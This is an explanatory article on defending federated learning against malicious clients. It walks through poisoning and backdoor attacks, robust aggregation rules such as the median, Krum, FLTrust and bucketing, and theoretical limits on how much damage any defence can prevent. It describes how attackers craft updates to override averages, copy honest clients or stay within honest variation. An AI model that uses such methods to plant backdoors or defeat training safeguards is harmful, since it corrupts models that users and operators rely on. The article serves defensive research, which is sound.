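# Is a foolproof defence against malicious clients in federated learning possible?

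## What is federated learning, and what would a foolproof defence have to do?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners hold, without first gathering the data in one place. These owners, called clients, may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. A central server coordinates the training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with phones in mind. The most useful data on a phone are everything its owner types, including passwords, and every photo they take. These are also the data people would least like to upload. Google has since used federated learning to train next-word prediction for Gboard, its Android keyboard. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Apple has used it for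 speech recognition in Siri, and groups of hospitals and banks have used it for medical models and fraud detection.

Federated learning is vulnerable because the server builds its model from the contributions of machines it does not control, so anyone who controls a client can contribute something harmful. Researchers have proposed many defences. Whether any of them could be foolproof depends on what information the server has and on what "foolproof" means.

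### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, the weights w. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data. It works out the gradient, meaning the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the model's error fastest, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this a number of times. Then it sends back the resulting change in the weights, its update Δ. The server averages the updates, counting clients with more training examples more heavily, and adds the average to the model:

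new w = old w + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … ,

where pₖ is client k's share of all the examples used in that round. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure FederatedAveraging, and it and its variants are still among the most popular in practice, as Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice*. To give an idea of the scale: one Japanese keyboard model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days on Google's older system, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million different phones contributing overall.

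The data stay with the clients for the sake of privacy. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will usually contain much less, and that the server has no reason to keep it after use. A stored database is riskier, even an "anonymised" one, because someone can join it with other data and identify people. (Updates do leak. For a very simple language model the gradient reveals exactly which words a person typed, which is one reason why many systems add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.)

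This privacy makes the model harder to defend. The server sends out a model and gets back lists of numbers. It cannot see the photos or messages behind those numbers, or the program that produced them, so it cannot check that a client computed its update correctly on real data, or used any data at all. The server also has to send clients the model, so an attacker can study the weights before responding.

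In some newer systems, such as the Gboard system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. Training runs on special server hardware that prevents even the operator from reading the data and lets outsiders verify which programs may use it. A phone therefore cannot forge an update, but it can still upload false data, and nobody at Google can detect this by reading the data.

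### What one client can do to an average

Suppose the model is a single number and ten clients take part. Nine of them send 1. If the tenth sends 491, the total is 500 and the average is 50. If it sends 9,999,991, the average is a million. The median, the middle value once the ten are in order, stays at 1 in both cases.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this weakness belongs to every linear rule, that is, every rule that multiplies each update by some fixed non-zero number λ and adds up the results. Let V₁ to Vₙ be the updates of n clients, and let U be whatever output the attacker wants. The malicious client, say the last one, sends

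Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ ,

and the honest contributions cancel out, leaving U. With ten clients, every λ equal to 1/10 and U = 50, the formula gives 491. Reweighting the clients does not help unless the malicious one gets a weight of zero, and for that the server would have to know which one it is.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows all the other updates before sending its own, which the owner of one phone would not. But late in training an attacker can largely do without this knowledge, because the honest updates are small. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, describe an attack in which the attacker chooses a target model w* and sends β(w* − w), where the factor β undoes the dilution from averaging. With 30 clients in a round and equal amounts of data, β is 30, and the next model lands close to w*. Such an update is conspicuously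 large, so the server can act on its size.

### What attackers can send, and what they want

An attacker can poison either the data or the model. In data poisoning, the client follows the training protocol but uses data chosen to do harm. According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), the simplest versions swap particular labels or shuffle them at random, and more elaborate ones use a generative model to produce the poisoned examples. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and writes the update directly, as with the 491 above.

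*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey that grew out of a workshop at Google, points out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Poisoned data always lead to some update, and a model poisoner could send that same update. A defence that copes with every possible update therefore copes with poisoned data too. The survey conjectures that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but reports no known proof. It also notes that far more clients may be able to poison data, which seems right, because a user can type nonsense into a phone without tampering with its software.

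Malicious clients differ in what they can do and how often they can take part. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) distinguishes attackers who fix their poisoned data before training begins from those who change it every round in response to the current model. It ranks attackers who replace the local training with arbitrary code above both, and those who also disrupt the protocol for combining updates higher still. A phone network may have ten million clients or more and select 100 to 1,000 of them per round, so the owner of a single phone might take part once or never, whereas one hospital in a small consortium can take part in every round. Most of the theory sets these differences aside and assumes the worst case, in which f of the n clients are malicious, or Byzantine. These clients can send anything, know the defence and the honest updates,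 and work together.

The attacker may want to ruin the model's overall accuracy or to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only on certain inputs while ordinary accuracy stays normal. A common example is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. Sun and colleagues mention a keyboard that suggests one particular restaurant whenever someone types "my favorite restaurant is". Any reasonable test will reveal ruined accuracy, but a backdoor shows up only if somebody tries the right inputs, and the defender usually does not know what the attacker wanted.

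Many defences against backdoors exist for ordinary, centralised training, but they tend to clean or inspect the training examples, or control the training process. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* that most of these defences do not carry over to federated learning, because only the server can defend the model and it has only the clients' updates.

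### Rules that replace the average

The most common defence is robust aggregation, which keeps the training round as it is but replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The same few rules recur throughout the literature, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) still lists them.

- The coordinate-wise median treats each weight of the model separately and takes the middle one of the values that the clients sent for it.
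- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also goes weight by weight. It throws away a fixed share of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both of these rules.
- The geometric median is the point whose total distance to all the updates is smallest. Malicious clients cannot drag it arbitrarily far while they carry less than half of the total weight.
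- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues devised, selects a single update. It gives each one a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the update with the lowest score.
- Clipping shrinks every update longer than some threshold M to length M, without changing its direction, and then averages as usual.

In the ten-client example, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. Clipping with M = 2 reduces the 491 to 2, which makes the average 1.1.

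Krum would fail if it didn't restrict each update's score to its nearest neighbours. Suppose the server instead chose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Eight honest clients send 1, one malicious client sends 442, and its accomplice sends 50. The average of the ten numbers is 50, and the average is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks the accomplice's update. Krum with f = 2 scores each update using only its six nearest neighbours, so the honest updates score zero and the server picks 1. The original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a slightly altered version that works for any f below n/2, though the error it allows grows without limit as f approaches n/2.

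### Three meanings of "foolproof"

The example so far is an easy case for these rules because all the honest clients sent the same number. If the nine honest clients instead send the numbers 1 to 9, one each, and the tenth client still sends 491, the honest average is 5 and the median of all ten numbers is 5.5. That error is small, and the median is far closer than the plain average of 53.6, but it no longer matches the answer the honest clients would have reached by themselves.

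In the strictest sense, a foolproof defence would recover exactly the model that the honest clients would have trained alone. Ruan and colleagues measure the shortfall in a single round with a number κ, such that the squared distance between an aggregation rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared spread of the honest updates around that average. Perfect recovery means κ = 0. But when f of n clients are malicious, no rule can guarantee a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 for one malicious client in ten. So when honest updates differ, no aggregation rule can guarantee exact recovery from the updates alone.

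A more modest reading asks only that the error stay under a known bound. The standard formal version is (f, ε)-resilience, which Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) define in *Robust Distributed Learning*. Write Lᵢ(w) for the loss of model w on client i's data, that is, how badly it does there, and L(w) for the average of Lᵢ(w) over the n − f honest clients. A training algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, with f malicious clients present and the server not knowing which they are, it outputs a model ŵ such that

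L(ŵ) − min L(w) ≤ ε ,

where the minimum runs over all possible models. In words, the result is at most ε worse, for the honest clients on average, than the best model they could have had. Whatever the malicious clients hold as "data" does not count. No algorithm can offer this in general once f reaches half of n. For neural networks, where even honest training may miss the best model, the theory settles for a point at which the gradient of L is close to zero.

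Whether a defence is useful depends on the size of ε. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a server that ignores its clients and always outputs zero. This server is useless, even though no attacker can affect its output.

A small ε would still not guarantee that no input of the attacker's choosing is misclassified, which is what someone worried about backdoors wants. L is an average over the honest clients' data. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in those data, a model with the backdoor can score as well on L as a model without it, so even ε = 0 would not rule it out. But this third demand is too strong for any defence against malicious clients to meet, because models that nobody has poisoned also fail on carefully chosen inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that tiny, deliberate changes to images often bring ordinary classifiers down to zero accuracy. A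 fairer demand is that the prediction on a given input should stay the same whatever up to f clients do. Exact recovery of the honest model would also meet this demand, which is a good part of its appeal.

### The argument for impossibility

The case against a foolproof defence is roughly that some harm always gets through because the server cannot check how a client produced its update. The data are private, so the server cannot examine what a client learned from. Training happens on the client's own machine, so the server cannot confirm that it was done honestly. The server can only compare updates with one another or with its own expectation of what an update should look like. But honest clients' data differ (this is called heterogeneity), so their updates differ too, and a malicious client can do some harm while keeping its update within the range that honest ones cover.

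Allouah and colleagues argue that minimising the honest clients' loss, even approximately, is impossible in general, mainly because of heterogeneity, the differences among honest clients. Meaningful guarantees become possible again once something limits those differences. The argument, if it holds, therefore rules out complete protection but leaves room for partial protection, possibly quite good protection. It also differs from the observation that attackers have broken particular defences, since a better rule might have survived those attacks.

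Some of these premises are firmer than others. The server cannot see clients' data or verify their computation because of how engineers have built these systems, and special hardware or cryptographic proofs might let it check a client's work without reading the data. But people's data would differ however the system was built. If those differences alone make a foolproof defence impossible, checking the computation will not change that.

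## Can the server tell a malicious client from an unusual honest one?

An odd-looking update may come from a malicious client or from an honest client with odd data. The server should ignore the update if the client is malicious but keep it if the client is honest, because perhaps no other client can supply the same information. Sometimes the server cannot tell which case it is in, whatever rule it uses.

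### Two situations with the same messages

Suppose ten clients each send the server one number. Two send 1 and eight send 0. The server is told that two of the ten are malicious, but not which two, and its task is to find the average of the eight honest numbers.

If the two clients that sent 1 are honest, the malicious clients are among those that sent 0. The honest clients then sent two 1s and six 0s, which average 2/8 = 0.25. If the two clients that sent 1 are the malicious ones, all eight honest clients sent 0, and their average is 0.

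The server receives the same ten numbers in both situations, so it has to give the same answer x. Its error is |x − 0.25| if the senders of 1 are honest and |x| if they are malicious. These two errors add up to at least 0.25, so one of them is at least 0.125. Answering 0.125 achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 0.125 in both situations. Choosing the answer at random does not improve the worst case on average. The median is 0, which is exactly right if the senders of 1 are malicious but off by 0.25 if they are honest.

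The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let f of the n clients send z and the rest send 0, with f less than half of n. If the senders of z are honest and f of the others are malicious, the honest average is fz/(n − f). If the senders of z are malicious, it is 0. So in one of the two situations every possible rule is wrong by at least

fz / (2(n − f)).

Here z is how far apart honest clients might be. If the server knew that all honest clients agree, z would be 0 and so would the error. The error also shrinks as the share of malicious clients falls, and is about z/2000 when one client in a thousand is malicious.

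Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that in the worst case, watching clients over many rounds does not help the server identify attackers. Their version of the argument gives each client a loss function instead of a number, and a minority of clients have a different function from the rest. That minority may be honest, or it may be malicious and send in every round what an honest client with that function would send. Any algorithm ends up with the same model in both situations, however long it runs, although the best model is different in each. The server can therefore lose accuracy even when every client is honest, because it has to allow for an attack.

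### Robust rules can fail without an attacker

The two-scenario argument gives a minimum error for every rule, but the common robust rules can do much worse. Karimireddy and colleagues describe an odd number of honest clients, split as evenly as possible between those holding 1 and those holding −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return whichever value the majority holds. These rules pick a value typical of the clients, and no client here holds a value near the average.

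The same thing happens in training. Karimireddy and colleagues removed images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so that each digit was about half as common as the one before. They then sorted the remaining images by digit and divided them in order among some two dozen clients. Roughly half the clients held only the most common digit, and one or two held all the rarest ones. Every client was honest. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 99%, but Krum reached only 90%, the geometric median 83% and the coordinate-wise median 80%. With evenly mixed data, all of them had reached about 98%. The lower scores overstate how well the models recognised digits, because the test images had the same lopsided mix. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, scores like these correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

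One robust rule, centred clipping, lost nothing. The server starts from a guess at the average, such as the result of the previous round. It pulls any update farther than a radius τ from the guess in to distance τ, then averages as usual, so an unusual client keeps some influence. However, the right τ depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server does not know. Karimireddy and colleagues found that a simple fixed setting worked well in their experiments, but they left setting the radius automatically as an open problem.

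### Attackers who copy an honest client

Karimireddy and colleagues also devised an attack, called mimic, in which the malicious clients all copy whatever one honest client sends. To choose that client, they watch the honest updates for about one pass through the data, find the direction in which these vary most, and pick a client whose updates lie far along it. The attack requires access to other clients' updates, which most real attackers would lack. A server could search for exact duplicates, but the attackers could presumably evade that check by adding a little noise.

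In the test, five of 25 clients were malicious. All digits were now equally common, but the images were still sorted so that each honest client held only one or two digits. Plain averaging kept 93% accuracy, while Krum fell to 37% and the coordinate-wise median to 64%. When the clients had evenly mixed data, every rule stayed above 90% under the same attack, so the damage came from copying combined with uneven data.

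Krum did so badly because of how it scores updates. With n = 25 and f = 5, it adds up each update's squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. The copied client has five neighbours at distance zero, so only 13 of the 18 distances add to its score. Krum therefore tends to select the copied update round after round, and the model learns mainly from one client's digits. Under plain averaging, the copied client counts six times instead of once, but the other 19 honest clients still count. Plain averaging is no defence against other attacks, however.

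### What bucketing repairs

To fix these failures, Karimireddy and colleagues add a step before the robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s updates each, and averages each bucket. It then applies the median, Krum or another robust rule to these averages. In the example where honest clients hold 1 or −1, buckets of two give averages of 1, 0 or −1. About half the buckets contain one update of each kind and average 0, so the median is now 0, the correct value.

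Bucketing makes honest inputs more alike by dividing their variance by the bucket size, s. But one malicious client corrupts the whole bucket it lands in, so the share of corrupted inputs can rise by a factor of up to s. The table gives test accuracies with and without buckets of two, from the MNIST experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues.

| Rule | No attacker, uneven digits | Same, with buckets | Five of 25 copy a client | Same, with buckets |
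|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99% | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| Krum | 90% | 93% | 37% | 53% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80% | 96% | 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 83% | 97% | 79% | 91% |
| Centred clipping | 99% | 99% | 92% | 93% |

Bucketing repairs most of the damage when there is no attacker. Against copying, it restores the geometric median's performance, but Krum still does poorly. This may be because Krum's theoretical guarantee with bucketing holds only when fewer than a quarter of the buckets are contaminated, whereas the guarantee for the two medians goes up to half. Five malicious clients can contaminate five of the 13 buckets, or 38%, which is above Krum's limit but within the medians'.

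Small groups can do little or no bucketing. Malkani (2026) notes in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* that four hospitals with one attacker cannot use buckets of two, and that six with one attacker get only three buckets.

The two-scenario argument still applies even where bucketing works well. For Krum and the geometric median, bucketing lowers the guaranteed bound on the error to the same order as the error that no rule can avoid.

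### Who pays when the server discards outliers

Honest clients with statistically rare data are most at risk from a robust rule. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and Bouchenak, who found that standard robust methods can filter out these clients, and that this particularly affects minority groups. The defence may therefore keep these groups' data out of the model, which could also be an attacker's aim.

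Malkani measured the effect on medical data from real institutions, with the defences on and no attacker. One dataset covered heart disease at four hospitals. The smallest, in Switzerland, had 30 patients in the training data. The coordinate-wise median gave that hospital about half of an equal share of influence. When Malkani weighted the hospitals by their number of patients, as plain federated averaging does, the median gave the Swiss hospital no influence. The lowest accuracy at any hospital was then 59%, compared with 63% with a weighted average.

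Large clients can lose influence too. In a dataset of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53% of the training images, and its updates lay far from the others. The unweighted median cut its influence to about half of an equal share, and the model's accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion, fell from 50% to 44%. In a set of cancer records from six regions, Krum chose the smallest region, Canada, more than four times as often as an even choice would have, and the standard score for ranking patients by risk dropped from 82 to 69. These rules penalise updates that lie far from the others, and which clients send such updates depends on the task. In the heart data, the unweighted median even raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital, from 67% to 70%. Unweighted centred clipping barely reduced performance on any of the three datasets.

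The conflict is sharper when the training method deliberately favours clients whom the model serves badly. One such method has each client multiply its update by its own loss, so clients with high losses send larger updates and have more influence. An attacker who inflates an update can look like one of these clients. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested H-nobs, an earlier defence for this setting that screens updates by their length. Over seven attacks, H-nobs threw out 22% to 36% of high-loss honest updates (the fifth with the highest losses), depending on the dataset, and caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious updates. Under the attack that was worst for the honest clients, it threw out 70% to 92% of their high-loss updates.

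A server also has to estimate how many clients are malicious, and too high an estimate can lead it to reject honest ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested this with their own defence, also called FUSE, set to reject four updates per round. As they reduced the true number of attackers from four to none, accuracy held steady, but the defence rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers. In the worst case, high-loss clients kept 61% of their intended influence, down from 84%.

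### Natural and hostile differences together

An attacker may do better by sending updates that are not outliers. *Fairis* (2026) makes this point about attacks on fairness, which make the model treat groups unequally while keeping overall accuracy almost unchanged. A rule that measures distances between updates therefore has nothing to detect.

Malkani tested an attack of this kind on the heart data. The malicious hospital sent an update that was one standard deviation from the honest average in every weight, well inside the range of honest variation. The worst-served honest hospital lost practically nothing under plain averaging but 9.5 percentage points under the median, so the robust rule made the attack more harmful, at least for that hospital.

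Malkani's study also shows how easily one can misjudge a defence when clients differ. A hospital that turns malicious harms the model both by sending a bad update and by no longer sending a good one. To separate these effects, Malkani retrained each model without the malicious hospital. When Cleveland, the largest heart hospital, attacked a server that used the median, the model lost about 19 points, virtually all of it because Cleveland's honest data was missing. When the largest skin-image centre attacked, the model lost 7.5 points from the missing data and 3.8 from the attack. Anyone comparing these results only with the attack-free model would have blamed the median for the whole loss. No aggregation rule can restore data that a client never contributed, and (f, ε)-resilience, which counts only the honest clients, does not require it to.

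*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, by Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), tested both honest differences between clients and an attack on the same task. Four operators jointly trained a model to predict when jet engines will fail, using simulated sensor data. Some operators' engines had one kind of fault and others' had two. Even when every operator was honest, averaging was almost no better than each operator training alone. The researchers then let each operator keep its own final part of the model and share only the rest, which closed about 70% of the gap to a model trained on the pooled data. This dealt with honest differences but did not stop an attack. When they also applied Krum to the shared part, a backdoor's success rate dropped to 2.8%, compared with 95% under plain averaging, and accuracy fell slightly.

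In the same study, the median and the trimmed mean failed completely once two of the four operators colluded, and only Krum still worked. This result calls for caution because Krum's guarantee does not cover this case. With four clients and f = 1, Krum compares each update only with its nearest neighbour, so two accomplices who sent identical updates would be at distance zero from each other and get a perfect score. Presumably the attackers in this test sent updates that differed from each other more than the honest ones did. Mitra and colleagues warn that Krum would probably fail against an attacker who adapted to it.

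### Can the server use trusted data of its own?

The two-scenario argument assumes that the server has no information except what clients send. A server with some honest data of its own can do better. In the ten-client example, a sample that represents the honest clients would show whether any of them really hold 1s, and so which scenario is true.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, built a defence on this idea. The server collects a small clean dataset, the root dataset, which by default has just 100 examples. In each round it trains on these as a client would and obtains its own update Δ₀. It then compares the direction of each client's update Δₖ with that of Δ₀ and computes a trust score

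sₖ = max(0, cos θₖ),

where θₖ is the angle between the two. An update that points the same way as Δ₀ scores 1, and one at a right angle or more scores 0. The server stretches or shrinks every update to the length of Δ₀, so that no client gains from sending a huge one, and takes the average weighted by the trust scores.

FLTrust performed well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when a fifth of the clients were malicious. Its error was 20% under an attack designed against it, compared with 16% for undefended training without an attacker. The median's error reached 75% under an attack tailored to the median. Depending on the dataset, FLTrust still worked with 40% to 60% malicious clients. It can pass the usual limit of one half because it uses the root data, not a majority vote, to decide which clients to trust.

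All this depends on the root data being representative. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class. In CIFAR-10, a representative sample has 10% from each class. With 40% from one class, the error under the tailored attack rose from 20% to 27%, and with 60% it was 68%. At 80%, the model did no better than guessing even without an attack. *XFED* (2026) also reports, for a dataset of purchases, that a more biased root dataset lowered accuracy without an attack and increased the harm from one.

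So a rough likeness is enough, but the server still has to know what its clients' data are like without looking at them. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that the server knows this. Sometimes, though, suitable data are easy to get. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), the provider had trained the model on clean images before involving any clients, so it could keep 1,000 of them. According to Cao and colleagues, Google has had its employees type on Gboard to create a root dataset. However, employees may not type like other users.

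An unrepresentative sample may also bring back the harm to honest minorities. If the root data in the ten-client example came only from people like the eight who sent 0, the server's answer would be 0 in both situations. When the two senders of 1 are honest, that answer is wrong by 0.25, twice the error of the best answer without trusted data. Likewise, FLTrust gives no weight to an honest client whose update is at an angle of 90 degrees or more to the server's.

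In practice, a server with representative data still needs the clients. On MNIST, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error of 21%, while FLTrust, which also used the clients' updates, had 5%. A hundred examples are enough to distinguish good update directions from bad ones, but far too few to train an accurate model.

The mathematical guarantee for FLTrust is less encouraging. It assumes that all clients' data and the root data come from the same distribution, which removes the heterogeneity that causes the difficulty. The bound on the error shrinks as the root dataset grows, but it does not depend on the number of honest clients, because the theorem allows any number of malicious clients, even all of them. The theorem therefore guarantees no benefit from the clients' contribution, which was very valuable in the experiments.

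FLTrust has done worse in later tests. Sun, Liu and colleagues ran it in their setting, where badly served clients send larger updates, with ten honest and four malicious clients per round. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy stayed at about 81% under three of seven attacks but fell to 44% under the worst. FLTrust was not designed for that setting, but its weaker results may well be partly due to honest clients differing in a way that the original tests did not include.

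Several defences try to avoid needing one representative dataset. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou, 2026) groups clients with similar data and gives each group an intermediate server that assesses its clients. On CIFAR-10 this improved on FLTrust by more than 50% under two attacks, but it requires trusted data for every group. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, the server generates artificial data from the sequence of past models, which attackers will have influenced if they took part from the start. *GShield* (2025) needs no trusted data, but it learns what honest updates look like during an initial phase that must be trustworthy, so an attacker could behave well at first and attack later.

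FUSE, the defence that Sun, Liu and colleagues propose, makes more detailed use of trusted data. From 20 labelled examples per class, the server works out what update each class would produce by itself. An honest client's update should be roughly a mixture of these, weighted towards the classes it has the most data for. FUSE rejects updates that are implausibly large or that no such mixture could produce. It can therefore accept honest clients with unusual proportions of classes, provided that each class looks similar across clients. Over the same seven attacks, FUSE rejected at most 10% of the high-loss honest updates on any dataset and at least 86% of the malicious ones. Its worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74%, compared with 44% for FLTrust.

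Sun, Liu and colleagues then attacked their own defence with updates that were plausible both as mixtures and in size. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% without an attack to 66%. They conclude that a better threshold would not have helped, because neither of FUSE's two tests can show that such an update is malicious.

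## How much error is unavoidable, and how many malicious clients are too many?

The server cannot always tell a malicious client from an unusual honest one, so some error is unavoidable even in a single average. Training repeats the averaging over many rounds, and the error that matters in the end is the finished model's loss. Both the size of the unavoidable loss and the number of malicious clients needed to make it unbounded depend on how much the honest clients differ.

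### Measuring how honest clients differ

The simplest measure is a single number G that bounds the spread of the honest clients' gradients at every possible model. Karimireddy and colleagues used this measure to prove that for any training algorithm there is a problem on which the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by an amount of order

(f/n) · G²/μ,

that is, by this amount up to a constant factor. The number μ describes how sharply the honest clients' average loss L rises around its minimum: at a distance d from the best model, L is at least μd²/2 above the minimum.

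Many ordinary problems have no such G. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest clients who each fit a line, with a single weight w, to one data point. One client's loss is w²/2 and the other's is constant, so their gradients are w and 0. Each gradient is w/2 away from the average, and the squared spread, w²/4, grows without limit as w moves away from zero. A bound based on G alone would therefore be infinite.

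They therefore use a measure with two numbers, which was already common in work on federated learning without attackers. The honest clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every model w,

average of ‖∇Lᵢ(w) − ∇L(w)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(w)‖².

The average runs over the n − f honest clients. ∇Lᵢ(w) is the gradient of client i's loss, ∇L(w) is the gradient of their average loss, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. At the best shared model ∇L is zero, so the bound reduces to G². G can therefore be zero only if no honest client could still lower its own loss by a small change to that model. Away from the best model, B allows the spread to grow with the overall gradient. In the example with two clients, the average gradient is w/2 and its square, w²/4, equals the spread, so G = 0 and B = 1. Ruan and colleagues describe G as roughly the distance between the clients' own best models and the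 shared one, and B as the difference in scale between their gradients.

### The breakdown point

With this measure, Allouah and colleagues proved a stronger theorem. An algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient on all problems with given G, B and μ only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

The fraction 1/(2 + B²) is the breakdown point. It is one half when B = 0, which is the previously known limit, and one sixth when B² = 4. The theorem applies when the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, and G is above zero. For neural networks, whose losses are less regular, the same formula with 1/4 in place of 1/8μ gives a lower bound on the squared gradient length that an algorithm can guarantee.

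The following table gives the smallest error that any algorithm could guarantee with 100 clients, G² = 1 and μ = 1.

| Malicious clients | B = 0 | B² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 15 | 0.027 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.032 | no guarantee |
| 49 | 3.1 | no guarantee |

B makes almost no difference with one malicious client in a hundred, but it doubles the unavoidable error with ten. The error rises steeply near the breakdown point. It more than doubles between 15 and 16 malicious clients, and with 17 it has no upper bound. Someone relying on the classical limit of one half would consider 17 safe.

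### Where the limit comes from

For B = 0, the proof is short. Each client has a loss of the form (μ/2)(w − c)², which is lowest at w = c. For f of the clients, c is some number z, and for the rest it is 0. If the clients with c = z are honest and f of the others are malicious, the share of honest clients with c = z is p = f/(n − f), and the best model for the honest clients is pz. If the clients with c = z are malicious, the best model is 0. As before, the server's safest choice is halfway, at pz/2. Its loss is then (μ/2)(pz/2)² above the minimum in either case.

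The limit on z comes from G. The honest gradients have a squared spread of p(1 − p)μ²z², which may not exceed G². With the largest z that this allows, the error is

(G²/8μ) · p/(1 − p) = (G²/8μ) · f/(n − 2f),

which is the theorem's bound for B = 0. With f = 10 in 100 and G² = μ = 1, z is about 3.2, the two best models are 0.35 and 0, and the error is 0.016.

To include B, Allouah and colleagues also let the losses differ in steepness. A group of f clients has the steep loss (α/2)(w − z)², another f have the equally steep loss (α/2)w², and the remaining n − 2f have the shallow loss w²/(2K), with K large. Either steep group may be malicious. If the steep clients at 0 are malicious, the honest clients' best model is close to z, because the shallow losses barely change with w. If the steep clients at z are malicious, the best model is 0. These two models are almost z apart, even though the malicious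 clients may be a small minority.

The limiting case, in which the middle clients' losses are completely flat, shows why the threshold is 1/(2 + B²). Of the n − f honest clients, f then have some gradient a and the rest have gradient zero. The average gradient is fa/(n − f), and the squared spread is (n − 2f)/f times the square of that average. If B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, which is equivalent to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²), the definition permits these gradients at every w, whatever the value of z, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

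With 100 clients and B² = 4, 17 malicious clients give a ratio of 66/17, or about 3.9, which is within the limit of 4 set by B². With 16 malicious clients, the ratio rises to 68/16, or 4.25, and exceeds that limit. In that case the middle clients must have some curvature of their own, which constrains the answer and keeps the error finite.

### What the theorem leaves open about a real dataset

Allouah and colleagues tested whether the breakdown point is low in practice. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that each held images of only one digit. Between one and nine malicious clients joined them and sent gradients with the sign reversed. The researchers tried Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, each strengthened by a step called nearest-neighbour mixing. All four failed to converge when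 there were four or more malicious clients, which is more than a quarter of the total.

A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2. Allouah and colleagues suggest that the theorem explains the result, and they may well be right, but the test is not enough to confirm it. Four rules failed under one attack, which does not show that every algorithm would fail, and known rules may break before the theoretical limit.

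The theorem also does not give the error for any particular dataset. It concerns the worst problem that fits a given G and B, which in the proof consists of carefully balanced bowls. A real attacker can choose what to send but cannot choose the honest clients' data. In another test by the same researchers, seven honest clients held a single data point each and three malicious clients tried four standard attacks. Robust training still succeeded but was slower.

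G and B are also hard to determine. Allouah and colleagues had to estimate them for MNIST with a heuristic, and they knew which clients were honest, which a real server does not. For convex losses, their formula B² = 2Λ/μ − 1 always gives a valid B, where Λ is the sharpest curvature of any honest client's loss. If Λ is ten times μ, B² is 19 and the breakdown point is below 5%. But a smaller B may also fit the same data, and the true limit would then be higher. So a server operator can seldom use the theorem to work out how many attackers a planned system would survive.

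### How close known defences come

A lower bound alone might leave every usable defence far worse than the theoretical best. Allouah and colleagues therefore also analysed ordinary gradient descent in which the server replaces the average with a robust rule. If κ, the measure of a rule's error in a single round, satisfies κB² < 1, the loss ends up above the minimum by at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²)).

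Perfect protection is mathematically impossible, but the damage can be limited. A rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would give an error of at most fG²/(2μ(n − (2 + B²)f)), which is exactly four times the lower bound, and it would work up to the breakdown point.

Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with the ideal κ, but nearest-neighbour mixing comes within a constant factor of it. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the earlier example, nine honest clients send the numbers 1 to 9 and a malicious one sends 491. For each honest number, the nine closest are 1 to 9, so each becomes 5. The 491 becomes 59.4. The median of the new list is 5, which is the honest average, whereas without mixing it was 5.5. A subtler attacker can still shift the median. If the malicious client sends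 10, mixing turns the list into five 5s and five 6s, and the median is 5.5 again.

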